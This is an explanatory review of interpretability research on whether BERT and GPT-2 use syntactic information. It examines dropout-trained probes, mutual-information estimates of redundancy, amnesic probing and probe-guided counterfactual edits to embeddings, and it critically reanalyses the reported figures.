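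The inclusion follows if the premise is true, but dropout does not ensure that it is. A dropout probe learns to use information that survives random masking, so it favours information that a few coordinates can supply without the rest. Suppose the parse can be read from a set of ten coordinates only when all ten are unmasked. At α = 0.4, the probe would receive the complete set in about 0.6 per cent of the masks, so it would be unlikely to learn to read that set if a simpler copy existed elsewhere. The language model's later layers receive every coordinate at once and could depend on the set.

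The premise also covers only the kind of syntax the probe is trained to predict. A depth probe, for instance, may miss information about which words are linked. The model might also analyse sentences differently from the treebank's scheme, in which case a probe could use all the information that predicts the treebank's parses and still miss some that the model needs.

Whether updating an activation changes the output depends on the size of the update. At (−3.2, 1.6), the dropout probe has updated both copies. A model that uses only the larger copy would receive a weaker signal than before, but for the same parse. If its output varies smoothly with that signal, the researchers would measure some causal effect. If its output depends only on the sign, they would measure none, which would be another false negative. Editing more coordinates helps to reach the copy the model uses, but can also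 disturb whatever else those coordinates encode.

### Coordinates and directions

The argument for dropout treats a copy as a group of coordinates that a mask can hide. Networks can also store information along a direction, a fixed pattern across many coordinates. An ordinary linear layer can read any direction as easily as a single coordinate, but a dropout mask that can remove a coordinate completely will usually only weaken a pattern spread over many of them.

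Suppose copy 1 is spread over 100 coordinates, each with the value 0.1, and copy 2 occupies one coordinate with the value 1. The two copies have the same length and are equally reliable. Dropout spreads the prediction evenly over the 101 coordinates, so copy 1 provides 99 per cent of it and copy 2 only 1 per cent. A plain gradient edit changes copy 1 from 1 to about −1.03 but copy 2 only from 1 to 0.98. Moving every coordinate by a same-sized step helps only a little, leaving copy 2 at about 0.80.

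If we rotate the space so that all of copy 1 lies on one coordinate, the embedding still contains the same information, and a model whose next layer is rotated to match would give the same outputs. But the dropout probe would then weight the two copies equally, and its edit would flip both. A standard linear probe that starts from zero weights and trains by plain gradient descent would produce the same edit before and after the rotation.

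Whether a dropout probe uses a copy of the syntactic information depends partly on how that copy lines up with the embedding's coordinates. Tucker and colleagues' argument assumes that this information is redundant across coordinates specifically. Finding that two separate groups of coordinates both carry the parse would support this assumption, but it would not show that masking makes the probe give every copy enough weight.

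### Edits that separate the copies

Perfect copies have the same value in every real sentence. Every natural embedding in the original example is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and on these a model that reads copy 1 gives the same output as one that reads the mean or the maximum. The models differ only on embeddings such as (1, −1), which no sentence produces. An experiment that edits one copy can reveal how the later layers read the copies, but it measures the model's response to a mismatch that never occurred in training.

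Copies in a trained network are unlikely to match exactly, so they will sometimes disagree slightly on ordinary text. Later layers may have learned to handle these disagreements, for instance by relying on the more accurate copy. Completely reversing one copy but not the other would still make them disagree far more than usual.

Dropout makes such conflicts less likely when it leads the edit to move all the copies, but the edit's loss doesn't rule them out. In the example with unequal copies, the dropout probe predicts exactly −1 at (−3.2, 1.6), where the copies contradict each other, but only −0.75 at (−1, −3), the embedding of a real sentence with the target parse. The contradictory embedding therefore has a lower loss than the real one.

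## Evidence that syntax is stored more than once

The argument for dropout probes matters only if real language models store the parse redundantly, as the two-copy example assumed. Tucker and colleagues tested this by cutting BERT's embeddings in half and estimating how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the parse tree. They estimated that each half contains most of the depth information in the whole embedding.

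### Mutual information

Their measure, mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an embedding Z and a word's depth D, it is

I(Z;D) = H(D) − H(D|Z).

H(D) is the entropy of depth, or the uncertainty about depth before seeing the embedding. H(D|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Both are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A choice between k equally likely options has an entropy of ln k nats, so a coin toss has 0.69 nats and a die roll has 1.79.

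Let Z₁ be the first 384 coordinates of the embedding and Z₂ the other 384. The test for redundancy is whether

I(Z;D) < I(Z₁;D) + I(Z₂;D).

If both halves contain the same information about depth, each amount on the right equals the total, so their sum is twice the total. If the halves contribute separate information, the two amounts add up to the total.

The sum can also fall short of the total. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, gives the example of two coin tosses and the question of whether the number of heads is even. One coin alone gives no information about the answer, but the two together settle it. Such information is synergistic. A standard decomposition splits the total into a part unique to each half (U₁ and U₂), a redundant part R that either half supplies, and a synergistic part S that requires both:

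I(Z₁;D) = U₁ + R

I(Z₂;D) = U₂ + R

I(Z;D) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves R − S. Researchers disagree about how to define R, but this difference is the same under every definition that fits the three equations. If S is not negative, R is at least as large as the difference, so a positive difference means that there is some redundancy.

### The measurement

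Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for BERT, because that would require the full probability distribution of its embeddings. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced an estimator called MINE that trains a neural network T for the purpose. Here, T takes an embedding and a depth and returns one number. It receives some real pairs, in which the depth belongs to the word, and some shuffled pairs, in which it comes from another word. Training adjusts T to make the right-hand side of this inequality as large as possible:

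I(Z;D) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T].

E is the average over pairs of each kind. The right-hand side never exceeds the mutual information, and the best possible T makes the two equal. If embeddings and depths were unrelated, real and shuffled pairs would have the same distribution, and the maximum of the right-hand side would be zero.

Tucker and colleagues used the first 5,000 examples of the Penn Treebank and took embeddings from the fourth layer of three versions of the smaller BERT: the original masked-word model, a question-answering model, and a model they had fine-tuned for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their estimator passed the embedding and the depth through separate layers of 64 units, joined the results, and passed them through two layers of 1,024 units. They trained it for 50 passes through the data in batches of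 32. The table gives the means of five trials in nats, all with standard deviations below 0.2. The last column is the sum of the two halves minus the whole.

| Model | First half | Second half | Whole embedding | Overlap (R − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Question-answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

If these numbers are accurate, they determine the decomposition almost completely. The redundant part can't be larger than the information in the weaker half, so in the masked-word model it lies between 2.1 and 2.2 nats, or about four fifths of the total. Another 0.4 to 0.5 nats are available only from the second half, and synergy accounts for at most 0.1. In the question-answering model, nearly all the information is in both halves. This is consistent with redundancy having hidden the use of syntax in the 2021 question-answering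 model, but five trials on one layer are weak evidence for a comparison between models.

### More information than depth contains

The estimates are probably too high, because an embedding cannot provide more information about depth than the entropy of depth. An entropy of 2.8 nats requires about 16 equally common depths, or more if some are more common than others. Few trees in the Penn Treebank go that deep. Kiperwasser and Goldberg (2016), in *Easy-First Dependency Parsing with Hierarchical Tree LSTMs*, report that 94 per cent of the trees in the treebank's training set have a height of at most 10, and 49 per cent a height of at most 6. A tree of height 10 has eleven depths, which allow at most ln 11 = 2.40 nats. The entropy is lower than that because each sentence has only one word at depth 0, so the depths are not equally common.

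The mean depth sets an upper limit on the entropy that also covers the deeper trees. For non-negative integers with mean m, the maximum entropy is (m + 1) ln(m + 1) − m ln m. Jing and Liu (2015), in *Mean Hierarchical Distance*, found a mean depth of 3.41 for the treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text, so the entropy is at most 2.36 nats. An entropy of 2.7 nats would require a mean depth of about 5.

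Their figure isn't exactly the one needed here, because they used a different parsing scheme, left out punctuation and the root, and averaged over sentences rather than words, which gives too little weight to the words in long sentences with deep trees. The difference in averaging seems too small to close the gap. In their data, mean depth rises by about 0.09 with each extra word in a sentence. For the average over words to reach 5, sentence lengths would need a standard deviation of more than 20 words around their mean of 24, which is implausible for newspaper text.

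The formula in the 2022 paper's appendix omits the logarithm before the second average, which is probably a misprint and does not explain the excess. The printed expression is E_real[T] − E_shuffled[e^T]. Its maximum is exactly one nat below the mutual information, so it would give −1 for unrelated variables. Belghazi and colleagues discuss a second bound without a logarithm, but it has e^(T−1) in place of e^T, which makes up the missing nat. If Tucker and colleagues had computed their values from the printed formula, the true values for the whole embeddings would be 3.7 or 3.8 nats, even further above the limit.

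A more plausible explanation is that MINE guarantees a lower bound only when its averages are taken over the full distribution, and here they are taken over a sample. Two features of the set-up could push the estimate up, the first of which is the small batch size. A few rare pairs with very large e^T can dominate the second average, and a batch of 32 usually contains none of them. The average then comes out too low, and subtracting its logarithm makes the estimate too high.

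The second is memorisation. The estimator has about 1.2 million adjustable weights, while 5,000 sentences of average length contain only about 120,000 words. Belghazi and colleagues prove that the estimate comes close to the best value the network could reach if the sample is large enough, but for a network of this size and an error of 0.1 nats, their condition requires more than a billion samples. A smaller sample may be enough in practice, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

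Memorisation would be especially damaging to this test. Each half of an embedding has 384 numbers, which is more than enough to identify every word in the sample. A network that had memorised each word's depth would return the full entropy of depth for the first half, the second half and the whole, so the halves would appear completely redundant even if the depths were random. The paper doesn't describe evaluating the trained network on new sentences or training it on randomly assigned depths, either of which could detect this.

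Even exact values would not be conclusive, because an untrained network can also preserve enough of a sentence to recover some of its parse. The estimates are informative only to the extent that a small network can find the information and use it on new words. Repeating the measurement on an untrained BERT would show how much of the overlap comes from training.

The errors matter more if they affect the three estimates unequally. If all three estimates for the masked-word model were too high by the same amount, it would take an error of 2.1 nats in each to explain the whole overlap. That would leave only 0.6 nats in the whole embedding, which is hard to reconcile with how well depth probes work. But memorisation raises the lowest estimates most, so it could create an overlap where little or none exists.

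### One code spread over many coordinates

Even a correct measurement of redundancy between the halves would not show that the embedding contains separate copies. Suppose each of the 768 coordinates equals the same number s plus its own random noise. The embedding then holds one signal along one direction, and averaging the coordinates recovers it. If s and the noise follow normal distributions, and the variance of s is 100 times that of the noise left after averaging, the embedding carries ½ ln(1 + 100) = 2.31 nats about s. Averaging only half the coordinates leaves twice the noise variance, so each half carries ½ ln(1 + 50) = 1.97 nats, and the overlap between the halves is 1.62 nats.

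This code passes the test at any noise level, but it could not produce the false negative that Tucker and colleagues described. The best linear probe weights every coordinate equally, because that averages out the most noise. An edit guided by a standard probe would therefore change all the coordinates, even without dropout. A false negative from mismatch requires a copy that a probe can leave out with little loss of accuracy, and the test does not check for such a copy.

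The test can also miss copies. If the first half of the embedding held two complete copies of the parse and the second half held none, the overlap would be zero. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of dividing the embedding might characterise the redundancy better, and they claim only that at least some redundancy is present.

The information the halves share may not be a parse. A word's identity gives some information about its depth, since "the" is almost never the root of a sentence and a main verb often is. If both halves reveal which word they belong to, they share that information even if neither contains a parse. The test also doesn't measure tree distance, which guided the successful edits of 2021.

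Redundant storage also does not show that later layers use both halves. Jansma argues that a causal measure must involve interventions, and illustrates this with an OR gate, which returns 1 if either of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are usually 0, changing either one is usually enough to change the output, so their causal power is mostly redundant. When both are usually 1, changing the output generally requires setting both to 0, so their causal power is mostly synergistic. Jansma also applies the method to a small relative of BERT, but measures how pairs of words such as "horribly bad" affect the model's sentiment predictions rather than how it stores a parse.

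### Neurons a classifier can do without

Classifiers tested on new text give better evidence that grammatical information is easy to recover from part of a network. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied the smaller BERT model and XLNet, a language model of similar size with a different training objective. They treated each coordinate at each layer as a neuron. Including the vectors that enter the first layer, this gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons per model.

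They grouped neurons whose values rose and fell together over about 44,000 tokens of the Penn Treebank, then kept one random neuron from each group. When they grouped neurons loosely, they could discard 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy of classifiers on eleven language tasks.

The discarded neurons may not have been duplicates. The groups allowed an average distance of up to 0.7, where distance is one minus the absolute correlation, so neurons could be grouped with a correlation of 0.3, which means sharing only 9 per cent of their variance. The classifiers may have kept their accuracy because the remaining 1,500 or so neurons were plenty for the tasks. Some of the redundancy is also between layers. When the groups were much tighter, about 95 per cent of them contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring ones. Similarity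 between layers is expected in a transformer, and it does not mean that a single embedding contains two copies that a probe could use.

Dalvi and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of neurons that a classifier needed to reach at least 97 per cent of its full performance on each task. Two of the tasks, chunking and supertagging, are close to parsing. Chunking marks off the phrases in a sentence, and supertagging gives each word a detailed label for how it can combine with its neighbours.

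| Task | Neurons needed in BERT | Neurons needed in XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 290 | 280 |
| Semantic tags | 330 | 290 |
| Supertagging | 330 | 690 |
| Chunking | 750 | 660 |

Even chunking, the most demanding task for BERT, needed less than 8 per cent of the model's neurons. But this does not prove that the other neurons hold the same information. They could be irrelevant to the task, and Dalvi and colleagues deliberately count irrelevant neurons as redundant. To find a second copy, they would have had to remove the 750 best neurons for chunking and train a new classifier on the rest. They also remark that neural networks are distributed by design and therefore "innately redundant", which is as consistent with a single code spread across many neurons as with several copies.

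### Rounds of removal

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, came closer to such a test, although they were studying which information BERT uses. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the final layer of the smaller BERT, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. The single-direction code above would take one round, because removing that direction removes all information about s from the embedding. A property that takes many rounds to remove therefore occupies more than one direction. The comparison of halves cannot establish this.

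They report that each round removes as many directions as there are labels, so the number of rounds is the number of directions removed divided by the number of labels, both of which are in their tables. They ran the procedure on embeddings of visible words and again with each word masked.

| Property | Labels | Directions removed (visible) | Rounds (visible) | Rounds (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
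| Dependency label | 41 | 738 | 18 | 20 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 13 | 15 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 22 | 20 |
| Named entity | 19 | 133 | 7 | 5 |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 18 | 17.5 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 11 | 26 |

The dependency label, which names the grammatical relation between a word and its governor, is the closest of these to a parse, but its count is the hardest to interpret. For visible words, the count is 738 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, and removing that many destroys almost everything in the embedding. When Elazar and colleagues removed 738 random directions, BERT's accuracy at predicting the visible words fell from 94 to 12 per cent. For hidden words, the count is 820, which exceeds the size of the embedding, so some directions must overlap, and the procedure stopped at about the point where there was nothing left to remove.

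The phrase boundaries are more useful evidence, because removing only a few dozen directions made them unreadable. The counts for these two properties seem too low. The half round in the table comes from dividing 35 directions by two labels, but a classifier with two labels needs only one direction, so the true number of rounds may be up to twice as high. The results for hidden words also reduce the concern about word identity. When BERT had not seen the word, a classifier could still identify the start of a phrase with 86 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, and the information again took many rounds to remove.

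Many rounds do not imply many complete copies, however. A round counts even if its classifier beats guessing by little more than a percentage point, so the later rounds may have found only traces of syntax. Their classifiers may also have used different cues, such as the preceding word or the position in the sentence, each of which predicts a phrase boundary some of the time. And a classifier trained on limited data will not find the ideal direction on the first try, so part of the signal remains for the next round even when there is only one signal. The accuracy in each round would be more informative than the number of rounds. If accuracy stayed high for several rounds before falling, that would suggest several directions that are each sufficient, while a steady decline would suggest partial cues.

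The count can also underestimate redundancy, because linear classifiers miss information stored in other forms. Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers and trained new classifiers on the layers above. For visible words, accuracy fell by only 6 to 13 points. Either the information had survived in a form that the linear classifier could not detect, or the later layers had recomputed it from the word itself. The results for hidden words favour the second explanation, at least in the lower layers. After removal at the second layer, classifiers on later layers reached only 33 to 42 per cent accuracy, compared with 32 per cent for guessing.

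## What edits guided by dropout probes changed

Editing tests more directly whether standard probes miss a copy of the parse that the model uses, which the measurements of redundancy could not show. If they do, and dropout probes reach such copies, edits guided by dropout probes should change the model's output more than edits guided by standard probes. Tucker and colleagues compared the two on four models in 2022. Dropout increased the effect of the edits in the masked-word model and the question-answering model, but no edit changed the output of the two inference models.

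### Models, probes and a fair baseline

All four models were versions of the smaller BERT. The masked-word model had only BERT's general training, while the question-answering model was trained further on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions without an answer. The two inference models classify whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Tucker and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, NLI, on MNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs. For the other, NLI-HANS, they added HANS, a set of pairs written to expose models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another whenever it repeats the other's words.

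They trained separate depth and distance probes for each layer of each model, using five random seeds. Each probe had three layers. The dropout rates ran from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the edits stopped at counterfactual losses between 0.05 and 0.3. A probe took about two minutes to train on a desktop graphics card. A full grid of ten dropout rates, two kinds of probe, five seeds and twelve layers would need 1,200 probes per model, or about 40 hours of training.

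The 2021 results are a poor baseline for these experiments because the earlier study used a larger BERT, partly different sentences, another stopping rule and less training for the probes. A fair comparison uses the standard probes of 2022 (α = 0), which differ from the dropout probes only in the masking. Tucker and colleagues trained these standard probes for up to 100 passes through the data, instead of 30, and stopped when the loss on held-out sentences no longer improved. The longer training made the probes more accurate and increased the effect of edits guided by a standard distance probe in the question-answering model, so part of the difference between the two studies is unrelated to dropout.

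The researchers plotted the output layer by layer and also averaged the causal effect over all layers for each setting. Early layers usually responded most, so this average can be small even when a few layers respond strongly. The error bars show how much the results varied between the five probes, but not how consistent the effect was from sentence to sentence, which the 2021 significance tests had measured.

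| Model | Suite | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | Coordination | 243 | The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall. |
| Masked-word | NP/Z | 150 | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. |
| Question-answering | Coordination | 256 | The stranger saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall? |
| Question-answering | Relative clause | 192 | The women and the men who were desperate bribed the politician. Who was desperate? |
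| Question-answering | Prepositional phrase | 256 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? |
| Question-answering | Agreement | 288 | The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green? |
| Inference | Ambiguous pairs | not stated | The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green. The keys are green. |
| Inference | HANS | 486 | The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced. |

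In the agreement and HANS suites, where only one parse is correct, the researchers edited towards that parse. In the other suites, they edited towards each reading and compared the outputs.

### The masked-word model

For the coordination sentences, Tucker and colleagues again measured the share of the candidates' total probability that went to "were", "are" and "as". "As" belongs with the plural verbs because it fits only if the man saw both the girl and the dog.

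Edits guided by standard distance probes worked, as they had in 2021, but edits guided by standard depth probes had little or no effect. At a dropout rate of 0.4, both kinds of probe produced much larger effects. In both suites, the average effects increased with the dropout rate when the stopping value was fixed, and with the length of the edit when the dropout rate was fixed. Depth probes showed these trends too, though their effects remained smaller than those of distance probes.

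The NP/Z suite is less varied than its size of 150 suggests. The published word lists produce only 75 different sentences, so the figure probably counts each sentence once for each parse. Of the 75, 36 are variations on "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran".

The researchers concluded that the masked-word model also uses a depth-based representation of syntax. This overturns the contrast they drew between distance and depth in 2021.

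The positive result is harder to attribute specifically to depth. Moving one link in a tree changes both depths and distances, and the embedding may encode both in some of the same coordinates. A dropout probe uses more of the embedding than a standard probe does, so depth edits guided by it may also change distance information. Applying a distance probe to the edited embeddings would help show whether they do.

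### The question-answering model

Unlike the 2021 suites, the new coordination suite tests the question-answering model on the same kind of ambiguity previously used to test the masked-word model. In "The stranger saw the men and the women were tall", an answer that starts with "the men" implies that both groups were tall, while one that starts with "the women" implies that a new clause begins after "and".

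When editing continued until the counterfactual loss reached 0.05, standard depth probes gave noisy results on this suite, and standard distance probes had a small effect in the expected direction. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the effects were larger and more stable for both types of probe. Higher dropout seemed to produce larger effects between rates of 0.1 and 0.4. Tucker and colleagues report that for layer 2 edits guided by distance probes, the choice of parse shifted the model's probabilities by at most 2 per cent with a standard probe and by roughly 20 per cent with a dropout rate of 0.5. They chose this layer as an illustration, so the tenfold increase may not be typical.

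Effects were smaller in the relative-clause and prepositional suites, which are closer to the ones on which the 2021 edits had failed, than in the coordination suite. But in all three suites, depth probes had a larger average effect at all nine positive dropout rates than without dropout. This consistency is better evidence that dropout helps than the size of the effect at any one setting, because it does not depend on a lucky choice of rate.

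Tucker and colleagues suggest that the order of the suites may reflect how strongly the model relies on each kind of syntactic relation. The order could also be due to the test sentences. A probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to change, and the 2021 question-answering model already strongly favoured one reading of the relative clauses before any edit. The prepositional suite again pairs each verb with a fitting noun, such as "poked" with "stick", so plausibility alone can determine the answer.

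The coordination suite may have been unusually easy to influence. Its word lists have eight slots with two options each, which combine to make exactly 256 prompts. Half of these repeat a noun, as in "The stranger saw the men and the men were tall". The researchers mention excluding such repeats from the relative-clause suite, but not from this one. If the repeats were included, the model had little reason to prefer one mention of "the men" over the other, and a weak edit could have shifted much of the probability between them. Separate results for prompts with two different nouns would show how much this matters.

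These possibilities affect the ranking of the suites more than the comparison between probes. Standard and dropout probes were tested on the same prompts and model, so the prompts alone can't explain why dropout increased the effect.

### Better edits from less accurate probes

Dropout often helps a network perform better on new data, but Tucker and colleagues found that it made their probes worse at parsing. Better parsing therefore doesn't explain why dropout probes guided better edits. For distance probes, they measured how well the ranking of predicted distances between words matched the ranking of true distances. For depth probes, they measured how often the probe found the root of the sentence. Dropout lowered both scores, and the results varied little between seeds.

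Dropout made the probes less accurate but their edits more effective, which rules out higher parsing accuracy as the reason for the larger effects. Longer training had made the standard distance probe more accurate and its edits more effective, so a probe's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well its edits will work.

The loss of accuracy fits the redundancy account, in which dropout probes also use the noisier copies of the syntactic information. But the edits could instead have had larger effects because they overshot, which can happen when masking shrinks a probe's predictions.

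### Giving the model the correct parse

Since the question-answering model responded to edits, Tucker and colleagues tried using edits to correct its mistakes. They wrote 288 prompts whose answers depend on noun-verb agreement. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", only the cabinet can be green, because "keys" would need "were". Each sentence has one singular and one plural noun, and half of the prompts use "was" and half use "were". A model that always chose the first noun would be right half the time.

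Tucker and colleagues generated the correct parse from the sentence template, used a distance probe to edit the layer 4 embeddings towards it, and let the model answer. They scored the answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. The edits raised F1 without retraining the model, and probes with more dropout usually raised it more. At the highest dropout rates, scores fell when the edits continued to the lowest losses. They suspected that these long edits had produced embeddings unlike any the model encounters in ordinary text.

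They chose layer 4 after trying layers 1 to 7 on a smaller validation suite with the same template but different words. The table gives the F1 and exact-match scores at layer 4, in per cent.

| Score | Dropout rate | Loss 0.05 | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| F1 | 0.1 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| F1 | 0.2 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
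| F1 | 0.3 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| Exact match | 0 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| Exact match | 0.1 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Exact match | 0.2 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| Exact match | 0.3 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

The differences between probes are small. Over all seven layers, 110 of the 112 exact-match scores are multiples of 1/64 after rounding, and the other two (60.4 and 56.4) may be misprints. The suite therefore probably had 64 prompts. Each score probably came from a single probe, because averages over five probes would often fall between these multiples. If so, edits guided by the best dropout probes each produced 42 exact matches, and edits guided by the best standard probe produced 40.

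A difference of two prompts could easily be chance. Both probes were tested on the same prompts, so only the prompts on which they disagreed help compare them. Even with only two such prompts, the dropout probe would do better on both by chance one time in four. With more disagreements, a lead of two would be even weaker evidence. Picking the best score from many settings weakens the evidence further.

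Nearly all the F1 scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that some answers received half a point. Under the usual scoring rules, which ignore the word "the", an answer such as "the keys by the cabinet" receives half a point whichever noun is correct. F1 can therefore rise when the model switches from the wrong noun to an answer that contains both.

Layer 4 also suited the dropout probes better than the standard probe. Using layer 4 instead of layer 1 did not improve the standard probe's F1, which averaged 72.5 at layer 4 and 72.9 at layer 1 over the four stopping values. The validation scores don't include the unedited model, so they can be used to compare the edits with each other but not to measure how much any of them helped.

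The main suite provides firmer evidence, with more than four times as many prompts and five probes for each setting, but the validation scores still show that longer edits can reduce accuracy. At layer 3 and a dropout rate of 0.3, the probe's exact-match score fell from 65.6 per cent (42 prompts) at a loss of 0.3 to 53.1 per cent (34 prompts) at a loss of 0.05. Longer edits had generally produced larger effects in the ambiguous suites, but on the agreement prompts they sometimes changed the output in the wrong direction.

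The improvement on the main suite shows that the parse can influence the model's answers, but not that the model uses the parse this way without the edits. The researchers supplied a parse that already links "which was green" to "cabinet", so the model only had to respond to the edited embeddings, without having to detect the agreement or determine what the clause describes.

Such a response counts as use under Tucker and colleagues' definition, because changing the syntactic part of the embedding changes the output. A stronger claim would be that the model works out the attachment itself and bases its answer on it. The model's mistakes before the edits suggest that it did not do this on many of these prompts.

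### The inference models

The same procedure had no measurable effect on the inference models. Both performed well on their own test sets, with accuracies of 86 per cent for NLI and 93 per cent for NLI-HANS. In the ambiguous pairs, entailment depended on how a sentence was parsed. For example, "someone saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" entails "the keys are green" only if "which are green" describes the keys rather than the cabinets. Both models predicted entailment for every ambiguous pair, before and after the edits. Tucker and colleagues used distance probes with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and stopping values from 0.05 to 0.3, and the edits never shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1 per cent.

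They also supplied the correct parse for 486 pairs from HANS. NLI always predicted entailment, which is right for half of these pairs, so its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. The accuracy of NLI-HANS stayed near 99 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that the models may not use syntax for the task, and that adding HANS to the training data may not be enough to make them use it.

This kind of test works poorly on a model that always gives the same answer, even if the probe is good. Suppose an NLI model gives entailment a probability of 99.5 per cent, which is odds of 199 to 1. An edit that divides these odds by 2.7 lowers the probability only to 98.7 per cent, but the same edit would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 27 per cent. An effect that would be obvious in the question-answering suites could therefore go unnoticed in the NLI model. Reporting the change in the odds, or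 in the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, would make the test more sensitive.

Accuracy on the HANS pairs is even less sensitive, because it changes only when a different label becomes the most probable one. NLI-HANS also had almost no errors to correct. It was 99 per cent accurate, with about five mistakes in 486 pairs, and its embeddings may already have contained the correct parse for the rest. Editing towards the wrong parse would be more revealing, because accuracy should fall if NLI-HANS relies on syntax to predict that "The actor danced" does not follow from "The doctor near the actor danced".

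The NLI model was wrong on about half of the pairs, so it had much more room to improve. Its failure to respond to the edits is therefore somewhat better evidence that it does not use the parse, and is consistent with the shortcut HANS was designed to expose. In the example, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, so a model that relies on shared words would predict entailment regardless of structure. But an edit might also lower the probability the model assigns to entailment without changing its prediction.

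Dropout reduces the risk that an edit misses the copy of the parse that the model uses, but it cannot make a nearly certain prediction easier to change. These models may therefore not use syntax for this task, or they may use it in a way that these prompts could not reveal.

### Dropout probes in GPT-2

Later in 2022, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues used dropout probes on GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it, in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. Two of the four researchers, Eisape and Levy, had also worked on the BERT study, so this was not an independent replication.

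A left-to-right model must process a sentence before its structure is clear. After "Even though the band left the party", the party may be what the band left, or it may be the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". GPT-2 cannot revise its embedding of "party" when it reads "went". Using a distance probe, Eisape and colleagues found that the embedding of "went" was closer to that of "party" than the embedding of "left" was. The tree recovered from the distances therefore changed, although the embeddings of the earlier words did not.

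Distances between complete sets of words don't describe a half-finished parse well, so the researchers trained probes to predict the steps of a parser. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step it links the top two trees, in either direction, or moves on to the next word. In the example, it has to decide whether to link "party" to "left" before it continues.

They compared three designs:

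- The geometric probe works from distance and depth. It makes a link more likely when the top two words are close together, and treats the shallower word as the governor.
- The MLP probe, named after the multilayer perceptron, passes the embeddings of the top two words through a small neural network that returns a probability for each step.
- The no-stack probe draws on all the previous words and keeps no explicit record of the partial trees.

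The MLP probe recovered links more accurately than the geometric and no-stack probes. Eisape and colleagues trained the MLP and geometric probes on the small and largest versions of GPT-2, but the no-stack probe only on the small one.

Before making any edits, the researchers tested whether the probes could predict GPT-2's behaviour. Replacing "performed" with "left" in "Even though the band performed" makes a following "the party" ambiguous, because a band can leave a party but cannot perform one. After "left", GPT-2 gave a lower probability to continuations such as "went on", and the MLP probe did the same for the matching parse. The probe and the model therefore change together, but a common cause could explain this.

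For the causal test, the researchers edited GPT-2's embeddings towards one reading or the other before the model predicted the continuation. The parsing probes received complete embeddings, while separate probes for editing were trained with 40 per cent of the input masked. In both versions of GPT-2, edits guided by the MLP probe towards either reading made the continuation that fits that reading more probable, and the effect was statistically significant in several layers.

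The largest effect appeared at layer 2 of the small model, where continuations such as "went on" became about eight times more probable on average. Eisape and colleagues report this as "3 nats", but an eightfold increase is 3 bits, or 2.1 nats, and 3 nats would be about a twentyfold increase. They acknowledge that the effects were small in absolute terms, since a continuation can become eight times more probable and still be unlikely.

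Two control continuations gave less convincing results. The continuation "that was raging" fitted both readings, and a full stop straight after "party" fitted neither. The researchers expected edits towards either reading to make the first continuation more probable and leave the second unchanged, but this did not happen. The edits may therefore have changed something besides the choice between the two readings.

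The study supports dropout probes less directly than the BERT experiments do. Eisape and colleagues say that a high dropout rate improved their edits, but they give no figures for edits made without it, so their results show that probes trained with dropout can guide edits in a second type of model, but not how much the dropout contributed.

Dropout was also not enough by itself, since edits guided by the geometric and no-stack probes did not change GPT-2's predictions in the expected way. The geometric probe failed even though it relies on distance and depth, the two properties that had guided successful edits in BERT. The comparison is loose because the geometric probe was linear, while the BERT probes had three layers. Even so, the success of an edit appears to depend on what the probe predicts and how it computes the prediction, as well as on how much of the embedding it uses.

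### Later tests of gradient-guided edits

Some later comparisons of editing methods did not test the effect of dropout. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, edited BERT's embeddings with neural probes to change whether a subject was singular or plural. They varied the probes' number of layers, layer size and learning rate, but not dropout. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares four methods on the much larger Llama-3-8B, but dropout probes are not among them. Neither study can therefore confirm or contradict the advantage that Tucker and colleagues found.

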